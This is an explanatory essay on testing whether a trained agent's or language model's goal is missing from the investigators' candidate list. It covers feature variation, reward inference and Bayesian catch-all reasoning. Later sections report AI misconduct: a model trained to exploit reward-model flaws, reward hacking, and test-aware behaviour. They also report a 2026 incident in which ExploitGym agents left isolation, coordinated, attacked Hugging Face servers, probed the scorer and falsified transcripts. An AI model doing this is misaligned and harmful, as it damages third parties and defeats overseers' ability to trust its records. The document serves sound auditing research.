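Observers who don't suspect the door have to change many features to see whether any matters. Suppose they record 20 features besides redness, size and nearness to the agent, such as which object is nearest to the door, which is shiniest, and whether the light is on. They start with a training layout and change one feature at a time, making sure that all three candidates still pick out the same object. They run each changed layout four times and raise the alarm if the agent refuses that object every time.

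If one of the candidates is the true goal, this happens by chance in any one layout with probability 0.15⁴, or 0.0005. Over 20 layouts, the false-alarm rate is about 0.01. In the layout with a different object by the door, the observers detect the missing goal with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81. The plan takes 80 trials, but the observers can abandon a layout as soon as the agent picks the shared object, so they need only about 24 trials on average if a candidate is the true goal.

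This method misses goals that depend on combinations of features. Suppose the door was always closed in training, and the agent takes the object nearest the door when the door is open and the red object otherwise. If the red object is beside the door, opening the door doesn't change what the agent takes, and neither does moving the red object away while the door stays closed. The agent takes a different object only if the observers make both changes together, which they never do. Testing all 190 pairs of features, with four trials per pair, would take 760 trials and raise the false-alarm rate to almost 10%.

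Changing the features at random takes less work. The observers again use 20 layouts with four trials each, but they change each feature with a probability of one half in every layout. The false-alarm rate is still about 0.01. A goal that needs two particular changes now becomes visible in a quarter of the layouts, and the observers detect it with a probability of about 99%. The probability falls to 88% with three required changes and 40% with five. These figures assume that the other changes don't interfere. Random variation produces small combinations often enough but larger ones too rarely, as random play did in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's games.

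When a layout fails, the observers can narrow down which change was responsible by restoring half of the changed features, testing again, and repeating the process.

Neither method varies features that nobody recorded. If the agent is attracted by a hum from a ventilation grille that is always in the same place, changing the 20 listed features will not reveal it. Using different rooms, or asking other people to build the layouts, will vary some unrecorded features by accident, but the hum's effect will stay hidden if every room has the same hum in the same place. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) similarly recommends qualitatively different experiments to protect against a wrong model of human behaviour.

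### Predicting behaviour from the history of training

The agent's training history can suggest which features to vary first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how well training history predicts behaviour in new situations. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, to teach neural networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession, such as a blue diamond and then a cross.

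Brown and Young tested 298 agents, 108 in the main analysis and another 190 trained with additional objects in some of their mazes. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs made from four colours and six shapes. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The agents behaved fairly consistently, although training had not required any particular choice between such objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that choices followed the Boltzmann rule. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

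They then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their method gives each object a value v, the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and predicts that an agent will reach object a before object b with probability

P(a) = exp(vₐ) / (1 + exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b)).

The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither object. To find the feature values, the method simulates training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. At each stage, it changes these numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to choose the current goal object. A table of 55 other numbers, shared by all the agents, determines how quickly they come to value each feature and how strongly learning about one feature affects another.

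The average divergence between the predictions and the observed behaviour was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all three outcomes were equally likely. The method correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs without near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes where the agent reached neither object, so part of the accuracy came from predicting whether the agent would reach either object.

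The method predicted less accurately when it had learned only from agents with one stage of training and had to predict agents with two, with the divergence rising to 0.185. It also captured the order of training poorly. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's preferences considerably, yet a version of the method that ignored order did almost as well overall, with a divergence of 0.153.

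Combinations of features may explain some of the remaining error. Even when Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's behaviour, adding the values for colour and shape left a divergence of 0.125. Giving every object its own value reduced it to 0.092, though some of that improvement may come from using more than twice as many fitted values. A version of their prediction method that included interactions between features did worse than the original, so they had not found a good way to predict preferences for particular combinations.

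Early goals persisted through later training, which is the most useful finding for observers looking for a missing goal. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. A candidate set based only on the final stage of training would have omitted both preferences. Observers should therefore vary features that any earlier stage rewarded, and also features that are easy for the network to learn, which in these mazes were usually shapes rather than colours. But all the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so other systems may favour different features.

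### Searching for rare distinguishing situations

A computer can also search for revealing situations by trying many of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses such a search during training. An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the reward the best possible agent would get and the reward this agent gets. An adversary picks levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent pursues the wrong goal, its regret should be high in levels where the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behaviour, so the adversary will keep choosing those levels.

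In one of their environments, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner does well in most levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a mouse if the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere is small enough, because the reward it loses in those levels may be too small for training to rule it out. Training that came close to minimising the highest regret would rule it out, because the adversary could choose only the rare levels.

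The experimental results were largely consistent with this. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. With all the regret-based methods, it learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels did, and some methods needed even fewer. The most advanced method could make random changes to levels and had access to the highest possible reward in each. It was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

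An adversary that only replays levels from the training distribution cannot find distinguishing levels if the distribution contains none. Editing levels solved this in the cheese maze, but only when the edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The search can also fail when regret is estimated badly. In a harder environment with keys and chests, one method estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had obtained. The agent rarely did well in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates there were too low, and the method performed worse than ordinary training.

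The search also needs a reliable reward for the intended goal, including in the rare levels. High regret under that reward shows that the agent is not pursuing the intended goal effectively, but another candidate might still explain its behavior. To test the whole list, the observers could compute the agent's regret under every candidate's reward function, on a common scale, and search for levels where even the lowest regret is high. If the agent takes the object nearest to the door in the joint-prediction layout, its regret is 1 under all three candidates. If it takes the largest object in a ranking layout, its regret under "largest" is 0, so the search would pass over that layout.

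A search through thousands of levels will also find many accidental errors, so the observers should test the candidates on fresh runs of the levels it selects.

### Features that the demonstrations left open

Robots that learn from people can sometimes detect which features their teachers have not shown them how to handle. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. From the demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't paying attention to it.

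The robot computes how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with the variance in simulations where an agent either optimised or ignored the feature, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model supplies the prior by estimating which features are likely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

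In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers have the robot show the person two movements and ask which she prefers. They make the robot's prior flat for the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain compare different values of those features. In simulation, this prior improved on the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

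Both methods assume that the relevant features are on the robot's list. If the laptop's distance were not on it, the robot would not notice that the distance varied or ask about it. Observers of a trained agent can use the same statistics in reverse, by looking for recorded features that vary surprisingly little across its choices. In varied layouts, the chosen object would nearly always be close to the door, even though no candidate goal mentions the door. But observers could find this pattern only if someone had recorded the distance to the door. The training trials would not reveal the pattern as unusual, because the distance would stay just as small under every candidate.

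### Checking competence in the test situations

The false-alarm rates above assume that an agent with a listed goal would still pick its favoured object 85% of the time in the changed layouts. This assumption becomes less safe the further a layout is from training. Suppose each changed feature has a 3% chance of confusing the agent. Changing ten features, the average in the random plan, would then confuse it 26% of the time. A confused agent may refuse the shared object repeatedly in the same layout, in which case repeating the trial would make the false alarm look more convincing.

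The observers therefore need to check the agent's competence in the same layouts where they test its goal. In Brown and Young's mazes, a simple measure is how often the agent reaches neither object, because an agent that often reaches nothing may have lost its way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their misgeneralising agents still scored highly by the standard of the wrong goal, but this check requires already knowing the wrong goal. Some of their test levels had no solution, so they judged performance against agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels. If the observed agent can follow instructions, the observers can ask it to fetch the shared object in the changed layout.

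The repeat test also applies to the refusals. Four refusals would all fall on the same alternative 1 time in 27 if the agent chose at random, compared with about 64% of the time if it wanted the object nearest to the door. But a broken skill can also produce consistent refusals, so the observers still need to check separately whether the agent can reach the shared object.

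## Checking goal hypotheses about language models

In the four-object room, a goal and a value of β gave the probability of every choice. Nobody has such a formula for a language model. Its candidate goals are sentences, such as "give accurate answers" or "win the user's approval". Its actions are texts or tool calls, which are commands that make another program do something, such as run code or open a file. A person or a second language model has to read the sentence and predict what a model with that goal would do. Either can make mistakes, so a failed prediction isn't always evidence against the goal.

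The repeat test is easy to run on a language model, because investigators can give it the same prompt dozens of times in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them. They can also instruct the model to pursue a goal they choose, then use its behaviour to test how good the predictor is.

### Forecasting held-out choices

A predictive check of written goals can follow five steps.

1. Write down each candidate goal, including what the model should do when the goal conflicts with its instructions. Leave the wording alone after that.
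2. Collect prompts that played no part in writing the candidates, preferably on new topics, and offer the model a few options in each. If it answers in free text, someone who has not seen the forecasts sorts the answers into categories such as "complies", "refuses" and "asks a question".
3. Give the predictor one candidate and one prompt at a time, and record how probable it considers each option. It must not see the model's answers.
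4. Have the same predictor forecast the same choices without any goal.
5. Give the model each prompt several times to measure how consistent its answers are.

The predictor must forecast the model's behavior before seeing it, because a goal stated in words is easy to reinterpret to fit whatever the model did. For example, recommending an expensive laptop could be explained by "be helpful" as concern for quality, and recommending a cheap one as concern for the user's budget. When a model works through a long task with tools, the predictor should forecast one step at a time from the actual history, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm does.

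Forecasts made without a goal serve as a baseline, because some behavior is predictable whatever the system's goals are. For example, anyone who has used chatbots expects them to refuse to help with a burglary. A predictor that is itself a language model may also forecast what it would do in the same position. To test for this, investigators can give it a goal they know to be false. If its forecasts barely change, it is not using the goal, and its accuracy is not evidence for any candidate.

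The model's own consistency sets a ceiling. If it answers the same prompt differently from one run to the next, no predictor can be right every time. The best strategy is to name the model's most common answer to each prompt, which has an accuracy of

C = the average over prompts of max P(a | prompt),

where P(a | prompt) is the probability that the model gives answer a.

The rate at which two runs agree is usually too low to use as the ceiling. If a model gives its usual answer 92% of the time and there are two options, two runs agree with probability 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%. With two options and an agreement rate of A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, or between 85% and 92% in this example. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the model's consistency varies between prompts.

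More runs per prompt narrow the range, but they can introduce the opposite error. If a model answers at random between two options, the more common answer in a set of ten runs will make up 62% of them on average, although no predictor could do better than 50%. Investigators can avoid this by finding the most common answer in some of the runs and counting how often it occurs in the others.

### A gap below the ceiling

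Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two laptops in response to each of 400 held-out prompts. Investigators have three candidates for the assistant's goal and use each one to forecast its recommendations. They score each forecast against one new answer from the assistant, which gives its usual answer 92% of the time.

| What the predictor knows | Correct forecasts out of 400 | Accuracy |
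|---|---|---|
| No goal | 256 | 64% |
| "Recommend the cheaper laptop" | 264 | 66% |
| "Recommend the better-reviewed laptop" | 280 | 70% |
| "Recommend the laptop that suits the user's needs" | 296 | 74% |
| The assistant's usual answer to each prompt (the ceiling) | 368 | 92% |

The user's needs would rank first among the candidate goals, but a ranking wouldn't show that this goal closes only 10 of the 28 percentage points between the baseline and the ceiling. The assistant also chooses consistently in the remaining cases, for reasons that the goal doesn't include.

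The predictor might still be too weak, since judging which laptop suits someone is hard. To check, the investigators instruct the same assistant to recommend the laptop that suits the user's needs, and have the predictor forecast those choices. Suppose the predictor gets 89% right and the assistant is about as consistent as before. The 15-point shortfall in the original forecasts is then 5.6 standard errors, so a weak predictor is a poor explanation for it. The investigators must run the same control for the other two candidates before they can reject the whole list.

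Next the investigators look at the 104 prompts where the best candidate failed. At these rates, about 25 of the failures are slips by the assistant, and in the other 79 the assistant usually prefers the laptop that the forecast ruled out. Suppose it chose the laptop with the longer product description in most of those 79. The investigators can add a preference for long descriptions to the list of candidates, but they need new prompts to test it.

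The check has little power if the baseline is already close to the ceiling. If the predictor had been right 90% of the time without a goal, the three candidates could hardly have improved on it. A wrong goal can also reach the ceiling if it predicts the same choices as the true goal on every prompt, as would happen here if the laptop that suited the user always had the longer description.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

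Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ask whether any consistent set of preferences could explain a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually ten times per question, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies from one comparison to the next around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and

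P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices tests adequacy, because every function in the class can fail to fit. No utility function would accurately predict the choices of a model that chose at random, or that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues measured how accurately the fitted functions predicted comparisons left out of the fit, and found that accuracy rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

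A good fit doesn't show what the goal is, though. The 500 means describe a ranking without explaining it, and the left-out comparisons involve the same 500 outcomes, which already have fitted utilities. The method can therefore reveal that a written list of goals is incomplete only if investigators compare the fitted utilities' predictions with those of the listed goals. If the fitted utilities predicted 90% of the shopping assistant's choices and the best written goal predicted 74%, the assistant would have a stable ranking of laptops that the list doesn't explain.

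Fitted utilities can also reveal preferences that nobody would have listed. The utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly, so a candidate list based on the model's self-description could easily omit it.

They also tested whether the utilities predict the model's answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. Interpreting the remaining 40% or so requires knowing how often a model gives the same answer when asked such a question again. If it does so 65% of the time, the utilities may explain nearly everything predictable about its answers, whereas a rate of 95% would mean that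 the utilities leave out something that affects them.

Consistent answers can be misleading. When some models had no clear preference between two outcomes, they kept choosing "A", or kept choosing "B", regardless of which outcome had that letter, so their choices were consistent as long as the order stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which turned this habit into a 50–50 preference and made the utilities fit better. The shopping assistant's investigators should likewise swap the order of the laptops in half the runs. Otherwise, they may think the assistant has an unlisted goal when it only favors the first option.

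### Recovering a reward from two versions of a model

Two other methods compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, a program called a reward model imitates people's ratings to score the language model's answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. An auditor who has both versions of the language model, but not the reward model, can try to work out what the training rewarded.

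Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, assume that training changed the probability of an answer y to a prompt x according to

P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where R is the reward, λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule with the earlier model's habits as its starting point. To estimate R, they train a neural network to pick out the later model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the earlier one.

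R captures only what changed between the two versions, so it can miss a goal the model already had. If the shopping assistant had favoured long descriptions just as strongly before this training, that preference would cancel out of the equation and would not appear in the recovered reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained with five known reward models. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs of answers, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The researchers do not say in the main text whether these answers were in the network's training data. This comparison validates the method, but it can't be part of a real audit because nobody has the true reward.

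A second test, however, can be used in real audits. In a large-scale predictive check, Beigi and colleagues retrained the earlier model with the recovered reward and compared the result with the later model. When GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, it chose the retrained model's answer in 45.8% to 49.2% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference between the models.

However, the result depends on the diagnostic. In one comparison, the retrained model won 48.1% of the time and recovered about 94% of the gain in the true reward. But its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the later model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the earlier model before retraining, so by this measure about half the difference between the two versions remained. Two models can write answers that a judge rates equally well and yet differ in what they tend to write, so a win rate close to 50% is weak evidence that a recovered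 reward is complete.

*IR3* also breaks the recovered reward into readable parts and looks for those that encourage *reward hacking*, or giving answers that score well without being good.

A score built from those parts ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. But Beigi and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacked to find the parts. They acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacking that nobody has anticipated, the case that matters most when a goal may be missing.

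Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They compared completions of the same prompts by a model trained to avoid toxic language and by its untrained counterpart. Their reward is a weighted sum of features φ that come from the language model's own internal representation of the text. The probability that the trained model's text beats the other is

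s = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × θ·Δφ)),

where θ is the list of weights, Δφ is the difference between the two texts' features and α is a fixed scale. This is again the Boltzmann rule, for two options.

The inferred reward identified the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. On a second task, which concerned helpfulness, its accuracy was about 73% for both sizes. These figures should also be compared with the highest achievable accuracy, because both models in a comparison write something harmless in response to many prompts, and then even the true reward can't reliably distinguish their texts. Scoring the pairs from the first task with the toxicity classifier used in training would show how much of the roughly 25% error was avoidable.

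Bou and colleagues add data in five rounds and track how much the distribution over weights narrows. They treat narrowing as a sign that the ambiguity is shrinking, and widening as a possible sign of conflicting data or a misspecified reward. But their model cannot produce the second signal. They approximate the distribution with a separate bell curve for each weight, and once the fitting has converged, the variance v of each curve satisfies

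1/v_new = 1/v_old + α² × Σ Δφ² × E[s(1 − s)],

where the sum runs over the new pairs and Δφ is the difference in that weight's feature. Since s is a probability, s(1 − s) is never negative, so the variance cannot grow, however badly the reward fits. If it did grow, the likeliest reason would be that the fitting had stopped too early.

In one of their comparisons, five rounds of updating gave a far narrower distribution than a single round (the logarithm of its volume measure fell from −196 to −897), but accuracy on pairs went from 76.0% to 75.2%. The auditor became much more certain about the weights without becoming any more accurate. This is the same false certainty that Bayes' rule produces on a closed list, except that the candidates here are weighted sums of features instead of "red", "largest" and "nearest to the agent".

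Their uncertainty measure, the variance of the inferred reward, has a more limited use. It had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, largely because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. A high variance therefore indicates that a text is unfamiliar, but doesn't show that a goal is missing from the candidates. It can still suggest where to look for distinguishing situations.

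Retraining was again the most revealing check. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". The audited model didn't write this way, so the reward had clearly failed to describe what that model was doing. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. An auditor without the true reward could still compare the retrained model's text with the audited model's. Bou and colleagues worked with small to mid-sized models, and they note that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour.

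### When behaviour makes investigators doubt their list

Researchers have also planted goals in models to see whether auditors can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws that reward models supposedly have. One of its habits was to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The goal "be helpful" does not predict this, but a single odd habit could be an accident of training. Several unrelated habits are harder to dismiss if reward models are said to favour all of them, and they point to a goal missing from the list. Four teams audited the model without knowing its goal, and three uncovered it. However, their task was to look for concerning behaviour, so they had a reason to doubt the obvious candidates from the start.

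Investigators of a real incident in July 2026 had to choose between explanations without knowing the answer. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", which is data that proves it got in. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

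METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than trying to steal the answers, which would be the simplest explanation.

The strongest evidence against the simple explanation is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the flag for any of their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents had this universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. If they had only wanted the flags, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face three days later.

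The agents held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Before the attack, they had tried to replace the target programs, alter their logs and set up "trip-wires" that would send back information about the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. An interest in the scorer explains all this much better than a search for answers does. Many agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

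The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, and the scorer would have accepted the flags.

An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have concluded that they didn't care about passing, since they had a winning answer and didn't use it. This would be like inferring that someone who walked to a closed café wanted a walk, when they didn't know the café was closed.

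"Pass your own task" also leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, such as trying to take down their own target program, because the results would help the others. METR reports that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers. But the volunteers often sacrificed less than it appears. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for ones with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which may explain part of this behaviour.

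METR called its answers preliminary. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is a particular problem when judging motives. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

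The investigators also had no access to the internal research model behind the other 95%, so they couldn't run it in new situations. A test could have separated the two motives by giving agents the scorer's code but no way to generate flags. Agents that wanted answers would still have had a reason to attack Hugging Face, while those that wanted to understand the scorer would not. Without such a test, METR's judgement rests on a record that the investigators had already seen when they formed that judgement.

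### When a model recognises a test

The ExploitGym agents knew they were taking a test, and many tried to influence what the scorer would see. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Some earlier counts with looser criteria were around 50%. About 7% made a transcript show a false command or result. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. These percentages describe agents that had found the message board, so they are not estimates for language models in general.

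Any predictive check assumes that the record shows what the agent did, so tampering with the record can undermine it. A model can also mislead the check without altering the record, if it behaves differently when it expects to be scored. Its answers to held-out prompts may then fit a listed goal perfectly even if its true goal is not on the list, because the held-out prompts look as much like a test as the others.

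Suppose a model mistakes only 5% of test prompts for real use, and a missing goal would affect its behaviour in a tenth of those. Only 0.5% of the prompts would then distinguish the missing goal from the candidates, and investigators would need about 600 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one that does. If the model recognises every test, no number of prompts is enough. A passed check therefore supports a goal only under conditions like those of the test, including the model's belief that it is being tested.

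Investigators can make the prompts more realistic by taking them from actual use. They can also ask the model, in separate conversations, which prompts look like tests, and compare how accurate the forecasts are for those prompts and for the rest. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar to the first method when they placed their preference questions inside long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. But the model still had to choose between two states of the world and reply with only "A" or "B", which few users would ask it to do.

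## What to conclude when a check fails or passes

To decide whether to trust their list, observers need the probability that the goal is missing, given the result, which a p-value does not give them. They can calculate that probability with Bayes' rule, but only if they know how probable the result would be if the goal were missing, and this is hard to estimate when nobody has described the goal.

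### A hypothesis without predictions

The *catch-all hypothesis* is that none of the listed candidates is right. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, credits the name to the philosopher Abner Shimony and illustrates the hypothesis with nineteenth-century theories of light. Physicists could not be sure that light was either particles or waves, so a complete list also needed the hypothesis that both theories were false. Bayes' rule requires a prior for this hypothesis and the probability of the data if it is true. Salmon points out that the probability of the data if a theory is true does not determine their probability if the theory is false.

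Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Leonard Savage argued that one can complete any list by adding "something else", usually with a very small prior. George Barnard asked him for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley suggested calling the prior of the unlisted hypotheses ε and treating all other probabilities as conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1. In the four-object room, an agent that wants "something else" might pick the red object always, never or sometimes.

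Ignoring the catch-all can be a mistake even when its prior is small. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show why in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents, named A to Z. The priors roughly halve from each theory to the next, from about one half for A to about 1.5 in 100 million for Z. Under each theory from A to Y, one ball is marked Z and the rest carry that theory's letter. Under theory Z, all the balls are marked Z.

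When someone draws a Z, theory Z becomes almost certain and the probability of A drops below one in a million. But if we leave the least probable theories out of the calculation, A stays at about one half, because the other theories we included explain the draw just as badly as A does.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can safely ignore improbable unlisted theories if some listed theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if one is certain that no unlisted theory makes it very probable. Observers of an agent can rarely be certain of that. When every candidate goal fails its check, no listed goal makes the agent's behavior reasonably probable, so observers usually have neither reason to ignore unlisted goals.

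Whether a long record is "reasonably probable" under a goal has to be judged against the probability expected under that goal, as in a predictive check, because even the true goal gives a typical record of 40 choices a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in an unclean one. All five tests are positive. If she began with equal priors, she is now almost certain the kitchen is unclean, although even an unclean kitchen would produce this result only about three times in 10,000. She then realizes the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

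To leave room for hypotheses no one has thought of yet, Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all a positive prior from the start. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its prior comes out of the catch-all's, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen.

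However, Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony in assigning no number to the catch-all's prior, and they leave the probability of the evidence under the catch-all undefined. The inspector can therefore calculate how probable the listed hypotheses are relative to one another, but not how probable it is that all of them are wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limit, and their model does not cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) also shows that their proposal loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's beliefs will eventually merge with the true hypothesis, and offers a version of the proposal that restores a form of this guarantee.

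One objection to assigning a prior probability to a missing goal is that the number is arbitrary. Nothing about the four objects implies that it should be 0.3 rather than 0.03. Another objection, which Wenmackers and Romeijn attribute to the philosopher John Earman, is that each new hypothesis gets its prior from the fixed share reserved for a missing goal, so less is left for later hypotheses.

### Updating on the result of a check

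The catch-all doesn't predict what the agent will do, but observers may still be able to estimate how often their check would fail if the goal were missing. That probability is the check's power, w. If the goal is on the list, the probability of a failure is the false-alarm rate, α. With a prior m that the goal is missing,

P(missing | failed) = w × m / (w × m + α × (1 − m)),

P(missing | passed) = (1 − w) × m / ((1 − w) × m + (1 − α) × (1 − m)).

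Here "failed" means that every candidate failed, and "passed" means that at least one did not.

Suppose the probability that the goal is missing is m = 0.3 before the check. Suppose also that the check fails with probability w = 0.8 if the goal is missing and α = 0.05 if it is on the list. A failed check raises the probability that the goal is missing to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.035), or 0.87. A passed check lowers it to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.665), or 0.08.

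If every candidate fits the training data and the observers test only on that data, the power is no higher than the false-alarm rate, 0.05. The probability that the true goal is missing is 0.015/(0.015 + 0.035) = 0.30 after a failed check and 0.285/(0.285 + 0.665) = 0.30 after a passed one, so neither result changes the initial probability.

The prior still matters, but people with different priors can agree on how much the result of the check should change their odds that the goal is missing. A failure multiplies those odds by w/α, which is 16 in the first example, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − w)/(1 − α), which is about 0.21.

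| Prior that the goal is missing | After a failed check | After a passed check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The false-alarm rate needs as much scrutiny as the prior. A rate of 0.05 assumes that the observers have the right model of how the agent chooses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their model is wrong, and that a wrong model always makes the check fail, even when the true goal is on the list. The false-alarm rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145, and a failed check raises the probability of a missing goal to 0.70 instead of 0.87. Repeating the check would not help, so the observers have to test the rival explanations separately.

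### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion about passed tests without using priors. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that a claim agree with the data and that the test would probably have turned out worse for the claim if it were false. She calls the probability of that worse result the *severity* with which the claim has passed. In the training trials, "the goal is on the list" agrees with the data perfectly, but it would have done so about 95% of the time even if it were false, so it has passed with a severity of only about 5%.

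Severity also depends on how well a candidate passed, whereas power depends only on the cut-off the observers chose in advance. Glymour's *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* sets out this difference with formulas. For a passed test, severity against a particular alternative is the probability that the alternative would have produced a worse fit than the one observed.

Suppose that in 5 of 40 layouts the object nearest the door is not the red one, and that "red" fails with 29 matches or fewer. If the agent wants the object nearest the door, the check has a power of 0.39. "Red" passes with either 30 or 34 matches, but the severity is 0.39 for 30 and 0.96 for 34. Thirty matches are about five times as probable if the agent wants the object nearest the door as if it wants the red one, so passing with 30 matches is evidence for the missing goal, while passing with 34 is evidence against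 it.

Severity cannot replace a fixed cut-off, though. Glymour shows that if the alternative is true, its severity score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample. Observers who required only a severity of 0.95 would therefore accept a false goal 5% of the time, even after a million trials. They should also require the candidate to pass the original check, whose power grows with the number of distinguishing trials.

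After a failed check, Mayo uses severity to judge how large a departure the data support. "Red" had 18 matches in the 40 varied trials. The claim that the agent's match rate is below 60% has a severity of 0.96, because a rate of 60% would have produced more than 18 matches 96% of the time. The claim that the rate is below 50% has a severity of only 0.68.

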